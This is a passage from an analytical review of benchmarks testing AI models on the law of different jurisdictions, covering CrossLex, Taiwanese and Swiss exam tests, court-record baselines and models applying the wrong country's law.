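The rule is at (g)(1) in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 12* (2023). *Assembly Bill No. 2801* (2024) moved it to (h)(1) by inserting a new subsection about photographs before it. According to NLIHC, a US housing coalition, that change took effect on January 1, 2025. The researchers tested the models in late 2024, so the citation was correct when the model gave it.

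This mistake made Los Angeles look slightly worse, so correcting it would widen the gap. Similar mistakes could affect the other cities, but it's impossible to tell from one example how many there are. Testers can avoid the problem by saving a copy of the relevant law on the day they query the models.

### CrossLex

A newer test applies the same idea to places with different languages and legal families. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare China, California and Germany on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. They wrote seven sets of facts for each issue, 385 in total, and turned them into 6,149 questions. Legally trained reviewers checked the answers and citations against official sources.

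In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on the guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent or later approval of the minor's legal representative. CrossLex turns such facts into three tasks:

- **Single jurisdiction:** The model chooses the right conclusion for one named place.
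- **Joint choice:** Each option contains a conclusion for all three places, and the model chooses the option in which all three are right.
- **Matching:** The model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each place.

The model also has to cite the law that supports its answer. The citation score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are correct) and recall (the share of the required citations that it gave):

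F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer requires two provisions, and a model cites three, of which one is correct. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The main measure, Grounded Joint, gives a question its F1 score if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong, then averages over all questions. Here is an example with three questions:

| Question | Answer | Citation F1 | Grounded Joint |
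| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Right | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 67% right | 80% | 47% |

In this example, only one in three answers was right and fully supported, but the Grounded Joint score was 47%, so the score is not the share of such answers.

### High scores on single places, low scores on matching

The following table gives accuracy on the three tasks for a selection of the models, along with Grounded Joint for the first and last.

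| Model | Single jurisdiction | Joint choice | Matching | Grounded Joint, single | Grounded Joint, matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 59.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
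| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 50.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 89.2% | 12.1% | 45.4% | 2.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right conclusions but fail to connect them to the right legal systems. They also find that models often answer correctly without citing the right law.

In the single-jurisdiction task, the strongest models did about equally well on the law of China, California and Germany, but many weaker ones did much worse on German law. Qwen3-8B scored 95% on China, 90% on California and 57% on Germany, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96%, 86% and 73%. Almost all the models with this pattern come from Chinese developers. The one open American model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 96% on Germany and 95% on China. The lower German scores may therefore reflect where developers built the models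 and the text they trained them on, rather than German law itself.

A high score on the joint choice is weak evidence that a model knows the law of all three places, because it could often find the right option by recognising one or two of the conclusions and ruling out the other options. Qwen3-8B got 89% of the joint questions right but only 57% of the questions about Germany alone, even though every joint question also requires a correct conclusion for Germany.

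### How the selection of questions raised the scores

Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the CrossLex questions, and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro screened them. A question went to the human reviewers only if all three screening models agreed on the answer and their citations matched the approved sources. Yang and colleagues rejected or rewrote the rest.

This screening removes questions that models tend to get wrong. Suppose that half of the candidate questions are easy and half are hard, and that every model has a 95% chance of answering an easy one correctly and a 65% chance for a hard one. A new model would score 80% on all the candidates. If the three screening models' errors are independent, all three will be right on the same 86% of the easy questions but only 27% of the hard ones. Easy questions then make up about 76% of the test, and the new model scores 88%, although its accuracy on each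 kind of question is unchanged. Models that tend to miss the same questions as the screening models would gain even more.

Screening can also hide an accuracy gap. If models know less German law, the screening rejects more German questions and keeps the ones models can answer. Scores of 98% to 100% therefore don't show that the best models know German law as well as Californian law. It would be fairer to have human experts choose the questions without seeing any model's answers, or at least to publish the share of questions rejected for each place.

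The results also can't show whether the gap that Curran and colleagues found has closed. The models they tested had to find and summarise a provision unaided, while CrossLex supplies the possible answers. Repeating the three-city test with current models would be more informative.

### Do the matching scores measure legal confusion?

The low matching scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are surprising, given how the questions were screened. A question could enter the test only if earlier models from the same companies agreed on the answers, yet the newer models failed more than half of the matching questions. DeepSeek's newer model also did badly.

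The pattern of errors is odd too. GPT-5.6 scored 48% on China, 47% on California and 51% on Germany, and got all three right on 44% of questions. If these percentages cover the same questions, it got none of the three right on at least 42% of them, even though a model that mixes up China and Germany can still get California right. On the same assumption, Gemini 3.1 Pro got none right on at least 48% of questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 on at most 4.5%. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, matched 78% of Californian conclusions correctly, compared with 47% for GPT-5.6.

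One possible explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers, for example because they were cut off or in the wrong format. An unreadable answer would count as wrong for all three places, and its citations would probably be lost too.

The published averages can be used to calculate separate citation scores for correct and wrong answers. Grounded Joint includes only the citation scores of correct answers, so dividing it by accuracy gives the average citation score for those answers. Subtracting Grounded Joint from the overall citation score and dividing the result by the share of wrong answers gives the average for wrong answers. For GPT-5.6, the average for wrong answers is (18.7 − 16.0) / 56.3, or about 5%.

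| Model | Citation score when matching was right | Citation score when matching was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 48% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51% | 48% |

When Claude, Qwen and GLM matched the conclusions wrongly, they still cited the law about as well as when they matched them correctly. GPT-5.6 and Gemini almost never cited the law well when they matched the conclusions wrongly, as would happen if those answers were unreadable. If these two models' readable answers also had similar citation scores whether right or wrong, their matching accuracy on readable answers would be about 86% for GPT-5.6 and 88% for Gemini, close to Claude's 87% on all answers.

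This evidence is indirect. The models might also have refused to answer, or given up on the questions they found hardest. A user would get no help in any of these cases, but none involves confusing Chinese law with German law. For Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, the citations suggest that the matching errors are real.

Other tests show that formatting can affect scores a lot or hardly at all. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models linguistics puzzles and found that a better program for extracting answers raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 61 to 75 but didn't change GPT-5.6's. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), 95% of 5,823 failed attempts were actual wrong answers, and most of the others were refusals or answers cut off by a length limit.

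Yang and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the raw answers and counting wrong, refused, cut-off and unreadable ones separately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, tracks formatting failures this way in each experiment. Separate counts matter for the smaller models too. Most of the single-jurisdiction scores fit a test with 77 questions per place, but no number of correct answers out of 77 gives Qwen3.5-9B's score of 98.4% on China, so some of its answers may be missing from the denominator.

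### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues also tested two ways to improve the scores. The first was retrieval with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. The system identified the relevant jurisdiction, searched its laws and passed the results to the model. This improved the choice of answers in some settings but raised the Grounded Joint score only slightly.

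They infer that retrieval alone is insufficient because models must also connect each law to the right conclusion. But the search itself may have failed to find the right provisions. A question about a teenager's online membership may share few words with the statute on minors' contracts, especially if they are in different languages. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the model the correct provisions directly. If its citations were still poor, the search would not be the main problem.

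The second method was fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning substantially improved the citations of small models, some of which matched or beat much larger commercial models.

However, the training and test questions covered the same legal issues. Each issue had seven sets of facts, which the researchers split between training and testing, keeping all questions about the same facts together. A model could therefore learn the rule and citation for minors' contracts from one teenager's purchase and reuse them for another's. With 55 issues and three places, it had only 165 sets of rules to learn. A test of whether fine-tuning helps with unfamiliar law would keep entire issues out of the training data.

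## Testing civil-law and non-English systems without confusing law, language and test flaws

In *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered 74% of multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official exams. It scored 53% on University of Zurich law exams collected in *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025). Taiwan and Switzerland both have civil-law systems, so civil law can't explain the difference. Legal knowledge may not explain it either, because the Taiwanese questions have four options each and the Swiss questions have sixteen. When Fan and colleagues gave seven other models the same questions with four options and then with sixteen, accuracy fell by 21 to 31 points.

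Civil-law and common-law countries usually differ in language and in the amount of training text available, as well as in law. A country's size and the output of its courts are poor guides to how much training text there is. Ukraine's public register holds 99.5 million court decisions, yet Ukrainian makes up only 0.5% of mC4, a large collection of web text, as Ovcharov reports in *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026).

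Exams also differ in difficulty and marking. Taiwan's exams include entry-level tests for civil servants, while the Zurich questions come from university law courses. For each essay answer, Fan and colleagues use the lowest mark from three AI models, whereas Chen and colleagues average the marks from two. Fan and colleagues also found that some models mark more generously than others, so essay scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

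### Holding the law or the language constant

Let A(s, ℓ) be a model's accuracy on the law of place *s* when the questions are in language *ℓ*. Suppose a model scores 85% on Ontario law in English and 75% on Quebec law in French. Ontario is a common-law province, while Quebec's law of contracts, property and inheritance comes from a civil code. The gap of 10 points has two parts:

A(Ontario, English) − A(Quebec, French) = [A(Ontario, English) − A(Quebec, English)] + [A(Quebec, English) − A(Quebec, French)]

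If a model scores 85% on Ontario law in English, 77% on Quebec law in English and 75% on Quebec law in French, the change of law accounts for 8 points of the drop and the change of language for 2. Testers can make this comparison because both provinces publish their statutes in English and French. They should also test the model on Ontario law in French and calculate the split again, because language may affect scores more for one province's law than for the other's.

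The 8 points would still include the effect of every other difference between the provinces, such as population. New Brunswick is a useful comparison because it is a common-law province with bilingual statutes and about a tenth of Quebec's population. If a model did worse on Quebec than on New Brunswick, Quebec's population could not be the reason. Louisiana can be compared in a similar way, in English alone, with Alabama, which has slightly more people, and Mississippi, which has fewer. A claim about civil law in general would need several such comparisons, since any one place may be unusual.

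*Multi-Legal-Bench* proposes two other designs. One compares Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which share a language but have separate legal systems. The other uses decisions of Switzerland's highest court, which appear in German, French and Italian. Both would help separate the effects of language and law, but neither includes a common-law country. Uenal (2026) wrote 395 questions on Swiss regulation in those three languages. The questions isolate the effect of language only if each one appears in all three.

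Translation can also introduce errors. *Multi-Legal-Bench* avoids translation by using original court decisions, but asking the same question in two languages requires it. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) uses 199 questions from Bangladesh's bar exam, in Bangla and in machine-translated English. To test whether AI models could catch bad translations, the researchers planted 16 obvious errors in the answer options. The weaker of the two checking models found only 3, so a lawyer who reads both languages is a safer check.

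### Taiwan's exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on Taiwanese law, a civil-law system with strong German and Japanese influences. Their benchmark has 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams held between 2020 and 2024, 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors, and 535 criminal judgments, five for each of 107 types of crime.

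On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 81%, followed by GPT-5 with 77%. Human candidates need roughly 70% to 80%, although this estimate comes from overall exam scores that include other subjects. Models did about as well on the 2024 questions as on older ones, even when their training had ended before 2024, so there is no sign that they had memorised published answers.

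Nearly all the models did better on constitutional law than on administrative law. Claude, for example, scored 89% on constitutional law and 78% on administrative law. Chen and colleagues note that constitutional law has few provisions and changes little, while administrative law has many obscure statutes that are often amended. All 13 models failed the same 290 questions, which involve 149 different statutes, including one on the organisation of the National Palace Museum. Taiwan has written statutes in all these areas, so the obscurity of the statutes is a better explanation for the errors than codification.

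GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the essay answers against the official lists of points that examiners look for. Five models reached the passing score on the exam for lawyers, which about 11% of candidates pass. None did on the exam for judges and prosecutors, which 1% to 2% pass. The two exams use the same questions but weight the subjects differently. On the exam for judges and prosecutors, which is worth 800 points without its Chinese essay, the top 3% of candidates scored over 100 points more than the best model.

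People marked the human candidates' essays, so saying that a model "passed" assumes that the AI markers are as strict as Taiwan's examiners. Chen and colleagues cite evidence from elsewhere that AI marks correlate well with those of human experts. But correlation can't show that the markers are equally strict, because if one marker gave every candidate 50 points more than the examiners did, the two sets of marks would still correlate perfectly. The two AI markers were also among the models tested.

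Fan and colleagues ran a more suitable check on their Swiss essays. Three Swiss-trained lawyers rated 50 answers. For each lawyer, the researchers checked whether that lawyer's rating or the AI markers' was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' ratings. The AI markers were closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This supports using AI markers on those exams, but not necessarily in Taiwan. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which covers the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, argues that human examiners are still essential where marks depend on the quality of legal argument.

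Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got the highest essay total, but its lead is not clear-cut. The AI markers labelled GPT-5's answers fully correct on 166 of 580 marking points and Qwen's on 115. A "correct" label earns 70% to 100% of a point's value, "partial" earns 30% to 70%, and "wrong" earns up to 30%. If all the points had equal value and each label earned the middle of its range, GPT-5 would score 42% and Qwen 37%. Qwen's lead must therefore come from the values of the points, from where the markers placed answers within each range, or from the exclusion of the 2020 exams from the totals.

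For the judgments, the models read the facts of a case and had to name the provisions that applied. No model reached 10% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5.7%. Of its citations, 24% were to provisions that don't exist and 70% were to real ones that didn't apply. The scoring program recorded the article, paragraph, subparagraph and item of each provision, so the right article with the wrong paragraph may count as an error. Separate scores for each level would show how many of the 70% cited the right article.

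The best score, 9.9%, came from Llama-Taiwan 8B, a small model with extra training on Taiwanese text. It got only 45% of the multiple-choice questions right, and Chen and colleagues attribute its citations to memorised judgments. This suggests that training on local text helps models cite cases. Whether civil law makes citation harder is still unknown, because nobody has given the models the same task for a common-law country.

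### The same law in several languages

Chen and colleagues also translated the 2,727 multiple-choice questions from 2024, originally in Traditional Chinese (the script used in Taiwan), into English and Simplified Chinese (the script used in mainland China). They report results for GPT-4o, which got 66% of the originals right and had similar average accuracy on both translations. Most of its errors therefore don't seem to come from difficulty with the language.

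The average combines differences that partly cancel out. GPT-4o did better in English on a law about officials' declarations of their property, which draws heavily on American ethics legislation and uses terms with precise English equivalents. It did worse in English on rules with local numerical thresholds, such as tax codes. In Simplified Chinese, the translating model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones, which made questions on estate and gift tax easier and questions on land rights harder. A similar average therefore doesn't mean that each question stayed as difficult after translation. Results from one 2024 model are also weak evidence about current ones.

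Testing on EU law avoids some of these problems because the same law exists in professional translations. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 languages, but only two to six for each legal task. When Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted EU laws into 567 topics, its F1 score was between 0.18 and 0.21 in English, Bulgarian, Greek, French, Maltese and Swedish. Such low scores leave little room for a gap between languages to appear. When the model picked out key phrases from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, its scores on a five-point scale ranged from 3.3 for Greek to 3.8 for Maltese, which was just ahead of English.

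Ioannou and colleagues conclude that results in English are generally more stable but not always more accurate, and that models tend to do better in languages whose grammar resembles English. They tested models that were small or are now old. The EU tasks also include the text of the law or judgment, so they test reading rather than knowledge of the law.

One of their results shows a much larger gap. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of EU laws had a ROUGE score of 0.18 in English, but only 0.05 in Bulgarian and Greek. ROUGE counts words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. A widely used program for calculating it discards every character except unaccented Latin letters and digits, so it finds almost nothing to compare in Greek or Cyrillic text. If Ioannou and colleagues used that program with its default settings, the gap may come more from the scoring than from the model.

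Language also affects cost, because models split some languages into more tokens than others. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that Ukrainian needed an average of 2.66 tokens per word and English 1.23 on the same sentences, a ratio of about 2.2. The ratio of 1.6 that *UA-Legal-Bench* gives for Ukrainian and English legal text actually compares two models on Ukrainian text. In its source, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), Qwen 3 used 3.90 tokens per word and Llama 4 Maverick 2.43 on the same Ukrainian court decisions.

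Text that takes more tokens costs more to process and leaves less room for documents in a model's input, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more errors. *Multi-Legal-Bench* reports almost no correlation between tokens per word and accuracy (r = −0.07) across 71 combinations of model and task. The nine models used only four ways of splitting text into tokens, so this test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

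### Different laws in the same language

Korean tests vary the law while keeping the language the same. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) compares questions translated from English into Korean with questions from Korean professional exams. The translated law questions follow American law. Scores on the two sets differed much more in law than in medicine, where the content is largely the same across countries. Medicine serves as a control because if translated questions were simply easier or harder than Korean exam questions, a similar gap should appear in both subjects. The larger gap in law could still be because Korea's law exams are unusually hard.

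In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test that includes images, accuracy on law and ethics was 27.6% for questions specific to Korea and 65.2% for the rest, although all the questions were in Korean. Translating Korea-specific questions from all subjects into English did not help. Gemini 3 Flash got 38 of them right only in Korean and 2 only in English. One reason may be that translation obscures local legal and administrative terms, or that the translated questions no longer match the Korean text in the images.

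Fan and colleagues' Swiss results suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. GPT-5 has the highest essay score, 70.2 out of 100, and models generally do better on international law and general legal questions than on Swiss law. They also do better in English than in German, but the English and German questions come from different exams and are not translations of each other. When Ioannou and colleagues used a four-option version of this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% in English and 51% in German. This 23-point gap could reflect language, or it could reflect the difference between international and Swiss law if more of the German questions concern Swiss law. The published data label each question by language and jurisdiction, so anyone could check by comparing scores on the German questions about Swiss law with scores on those about international law.

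### Baselines for tests built from court records

Many tests of non-English systems use public court registers because these already list the type of court, the form of each decision and sometimes the outcome. Researchers therefore don't have to label the decisions by hand, but a model can often score well on these labels without knowing any law.

A tester should begin with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In *UA-Legal-Bench*, models read the facts of a Ukrainian case and predicted one of six outcomes. The baseline was 61%, the share of cases in which the court had granted the claim. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy, 62%. It identified 97% of the "granted" cases but none of the "guilty" ones.

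Macro-F1 shows this problem because it is the average of the F1 scores for each outcome. A program that always answers "granted" has a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 1 for that outcome, which gives an F1 of 0.76. It scores zero on the other five, so its macro-F1 is 0.76/6, or about 0.13. Nemotron scored 0.23 and Amazon's Nova Pro 0.39. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, five of seven models scored below the 59% majority baseline when sorting Lithuanian decisions by subject.

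The next step is to run a baseline that uses no model. *Multi-Legal-Bench* tests models on classifying decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Its baseline is a keyword search that scans the first 1,500 characters of a document for the names of the possible answers. If it finds none, it gives the most common answer. On one Dutch task, telling court judgments from advisory opinions, this search scored 96%, because the document type is usually written in the text.

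The researcher then replaced the names of the possible answers with a neutral marker and asked nine models the same questions again to test whether they depend on the printed answer.

| Task | Keyword search | Search after masking | Median change for the models | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch, form of decision | 96% | 51% | −15.6 points | −47.5 points |
| French, type of court | 84% | 33% | −1.1 | −6.7 |
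| Polish, form of decision | 66% | 33% | −8.3 | −11.6 |
| Czech, form of decision | 56% | 46% | −15.5 | −26.0 |
| Lithuanian, type of court | 49% | 25% | −14.8 | −27.2 |
| French, form of decision | 45% | 17% | −13.9 | −30.1 |

A tester needs both the keyword search and the masked version because they measure different things. On the French court task, the search did well, but removing the names barely lowered most models' scores, so they must have used other clues. On the Polish task, all nine models still scored 57% to 71% after masking, although seven of them had beaten the search by only 1 to 7 points, which had suggested that they were just matching keywords.

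Printed answers also hide differences between models. On the Dutch task, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.6 points to 47.6 after masking. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on that task fell from almost 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original accuracy on five of the six tasks.

Even a high score on the masked text doesn't prove legal knowledge. All the Dutch advisory opinions come from one office, the Procurator General at the Supreme Court, and its name was still in the text after masking. A model that recognised the office could give the right answer without understanding the difference between an opinion and a judgment.

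### What a local lawyer should check

An earlier version of *Multi-Legal-Bench* reported that models couldn't identify the form of Czech decisions without worked examples. The fault was in the scoring program, which expected answers without accents. It accepted "usneseni" but rejected "usnesení", the correct spelling of the Czech word for a procedural ruling. Five of the seven models lost marks for spelling their answers correctly. After the correction, the range of scores rose from 0.3%–74.8% to 69.8%–93.1%. The fault had lowered some scores by up to 90 points and made worked examples falsely appear to give a large benefit.

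Anyone who reads Czech could have found this by looking at a few answers marked wrong. Finding other faults requires legal knowledge. In the French task about the form of decisions, the registry had labelled 165 documents "other", although most of them were ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation. Models usually labelled them judgments, and none matched the registry's label on more than 2.4% of them. These documents made up 21% of the task, and without them the models' accuracy ranged from 69% to 98%.

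The labels in *UA-Legal-Bench* may have similar problems. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently label 50 case outcomes, and it agreed with the test's official labels on only 70%. If every disagreement were a mistake in the test, a model that was always right would score 70% on these cases. A local lawyer could settle the disputed cases, and should also check a sample of answers marked right as well as wrong, because checking only those marked wrong would miss faults that raise a model's score.

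### Do models do worse on civil law?

The figures that seem to support this claim come mostly from comparing scores on unlike exams. *LegalScope* (2026) reports average scores of 82.5 for the United Kingdom, 74.0 for the United States, 65.7 for Australia and 60.2 for China. The three common-law countries differ by up to about 17 points, roughly three times the gap between Australia and China. *LegalScope* attributes these differences to the sources and formats of the questions rather than to the difficulty of each country's law.

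Ovcharov argues that models may handle civil law less well because common-law material dominates their training text, while civil-law reasoning starts from statutes. This is plausible, but *UA-Legal-Bench* doesn't separate this effect from those of the Ukrainian language or the shortage of Ukrainian text. Civil-law codes could also help models, because many rules collected in one well-known document could be easier to learn and cite than rules spread over hundreds of judgments.

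The best models do well on some civil-law tests, which is the strongest evidence that models aren't generally worse at civil law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 81% of Taiwan's multiple-choice questions right, and the leading models in CrossLex scored about equally on Chinese, Californian and German law, although Yang and colleagues' screening of questions raised those scores. These results don't rule out a smaller gap, because neither test compares civil and common law on questions of equal difficulty.

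The evidence is mixed on whether training on more Chinese text gives Chinese models a clear advantage on Chinese law. In *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests how well models write Chinese court judgments, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average scores for criminal, civil (private-dispute) and administrative cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max led on one measure for civil cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on another. Small models specialised in legal text did well on some tasks but often scored lower than large general ones. Local text seems to help, as it did with citations in Taiwan, but a stronger model may make up for having less of it.

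Accuracy can also change within one country, even when the language and legal family stay the same. Ovcharov's study of Ukrainian legal text tested how well two models classified the outcomes of court decisions from before and after Russia's full-scale invasion, using 168 decisions per period. Nemotron Super 3 fell from 90.5% on decisions from 2008–2013 to 61.3% on those from 2022–2026, and Qwen3-235B fell from 88.1% to 66.1%. A simple word-counting program, trained separately on each period, also fell from 86.5% to 69.3%, so the newer cases were probably harder to classify. The measured gap between Ukraine and another country could therefore vary widely with the years tested.

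The evidence therefore doesn't establish that models do worse on civil law as such. It better supports the narrower claim that they do worse on local and obscure rules, since this pattern appears in Taiwan, Korea and Switzerland as well as in the Australian state law that Curran and colleagues tested in English. In the few tests that keep the law constant, language mostly has a small effect on average accuracy, but those tests cover older models and seldom require them to recall the law unaided. A tester with a low score for Taiwan should report it as a result for Taiwan, on that exam and in that language. A consistent gap between Quebec and both of its common-law neighbours, in English and in French, would be much better evidence that civil law itself has an effect.

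## Detecting answers that apply the wrong jurisdiction's law

A wrong-jurisdiction answer applies the law of a place other than the one that governs the question. It differs from an answer that misstates the right law, because it may describe the other place's law accurately. For example, a model might give a tenant in Sydney a correct account of California law when the law of New South Wales applies. This can happen when the user names no place and the model assumes one without saying so, or when the user names the place and the model still includes law from elsewhere.

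Both errors pass the checks a lay reader is likely to make, because the statute exists, the link works and the rule is correct in some jurisdiction. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, point out that lawyers can verify citations, while self-represented users may treat an answer as the best legal guidance they can get.

The Open University gave chatbots the kinds of questions that its free online law clinic receives. The first answers often relied on American law, and often this was neither stated nor obvious. Even naming "the UK" as the jurisdiction is too vague for many questions. For example, England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have different laws on renting a home.

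When a model assumes a country, its answer contains clues, such as a mention of the IRS, the American tax agency. Foreign law is harder to spot when the answer begins "Under Australian law" but uses another country's law, because the reader has less reason to doubt that the law is the right one.

### Which country models assume

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured what models do when the user names no country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Each prompt went to four American and three Chinese models in both English and Chinese. The study also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Models received either no system prompt, one telling them to be helpful,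 direct and concise, or one telling them to give only one answer, their "single best response". This produced 2,520 answers.

A bilingual annotator labelled each answer with the country whose rules it mainly used, or marked it as covering several countries or none in particular. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the annotator on 125 (κ = 0.78).

Wang and Suresh publish separate rates for the American and Chinese models. The table combines them for all seven.

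| System prompt | English: US rules | English: another single place | English: several places or none | Chinese: China's rules | Chinese: another single place | Chinese: several places or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 1.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful | 25.2% | 1.4% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 1.7% | 53.1% |
| Single answer | 74.5% | 16.7% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 43.3% |

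The study's headline figures, 74.5% of English answers assuming the United States and 53.3% of Chinese answers assuming China, therefore apply only when the model is instructed in the system prompt to give a single answer. Without that instruction, the English share was about a quarter and the Chinese share was still about half.

The language of the prompt affected which country's rules the models used more than the developer's location did. Across all three conditions, the American models used US rules in 43% of their English answers and under 1% of their Chinese ones. The Chinese models used China's rules in 51% of their Chinese answers and 3% of their English ones. All seven models showed the same pattern under every system prompt.

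This disadvantages English speakers outside the United States. With no system prompt, only 5 of the 420 English answers dealt with a single place other than the United States or China. Someone in London or Sydney would usually have received a general or comparative answer, and almost all the remaining answers would have given them another country's rules. The Chinese prompts were in simplified characters, and repeating them in traditional characters would show whether models also give Taiwanese users mainland law.

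These rates don't measure silent assumptions exactly, because an answer that opened with "In the United States" got the same label as one that never mentioned the country. The prompts also read like encyclopedia headings, which may invite general answers. Models might answer for a single country more often when a person writes "my boss won't pay my overtime" and wants to know what to do.

### How often models ask where the user is

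Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location, but they had no label for answers that did, so they couldn't measure how often models ask. A newer test by Vals AI, an evaluation company, and NextLadder Ventures let 23 models search the web and ask follow-up questions about civil legal problems in six US states. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group. EconoTimes doesn't report how often the models asked where the person lived.

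A system can be built to ask for the user's location rather than leaving the model to decide whether to ask. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that requires users to select their location before it answers, then asks about other missing facts. The model doesn't have to guess the location, but it can still bring in foreign law.

### Foreign law in answers about Australia

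The best-known evidence of models applying the wrong jurisdiction's law comes from the Australian law firm Allens (2024), which tested five models in February 2024. It asked 30 questions in ten practice areas, including tax, employment and intellectual property, of the sort that a lawyer with about five years' experience could answer after some research. Allens put each question to each model three times, in a new session each time. Senior lawyers gave up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity. A single invented citation reduced the citation mark to zero.

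Every prompt told the model that it was an experienced Australian lawyer and should apply Australian law, so a missing location cannot explain any foreign law in the answers. GPT-4, used through Microsoft's Bing chatbot with web search, had the highest average score, 5.27 out of 10. The other averages were 4.27 for Perplexity, 3.99 for Claude 2, 3.74 for Llama 2 and 3.64 for Gemini 1. In 32% of answers, the supporting case or statute was missing or invented.

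Allens called the intrusion of foreign law "infection" and gave several examples. Asked about rights in a price index, GPT-4 referred to the European Union's database right, which does not exist in Australia. Llama 2 cited a real British patent case, *Kirin-Amgen v Hoechst Marion Roussel*, but gave it an invented Australian citation. Another model cited *Navitaire v Jetstar*, which is also invented. The real case is *Navitaire v EasyJet*, an English decision, and the model had apparently swapped a British budget airline for an Australian one and changed the court to match. (Allens attributes this answer to Gemini 1, while its partner firm, in Linklaters' *Australia* (2024), attributes it to Claude 2.)

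The foreign law that appeared in the answers was more often British or European than American. Allens suggests that models may have learned that Australian lawyers prefer British sources to American ones. The questions could be another reason, because Allens adapted some from Linklaters' test of English law, and these may favour topics on which English or EU law has a distinctive answer. A tester who looks only for American law would miss many of these cases.

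### What improved in 2025

Allens (2025) repeated the 30 questions in April 2025 with six newer models, testing GPT-4o both with and without web search. GPT-4o, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 beat the previous year's top score. The share of answers with missing or invented authority fell from 32% to 23%.

Allens reports that the average mark for substance rose from 1.92 out of 5 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025. The 2024 figure matches the published scores, but the 2025 figure is doubtful, and the real improvement was probably smaller. Allens names only three models as having beaten GPT-4's total of 5.27. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 did not beat it, then given their citation marks and at least 1 mark for clarity, they could have averaged no more than about 3 to 3.6 for substance. Even with perfect marks in the other four runs, the overall average would then barely reach 4.3. The citation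 averages are also unreliable, because Allens gives Gemini 1.5 a score of 1.19 in one place and 0.64 in another.

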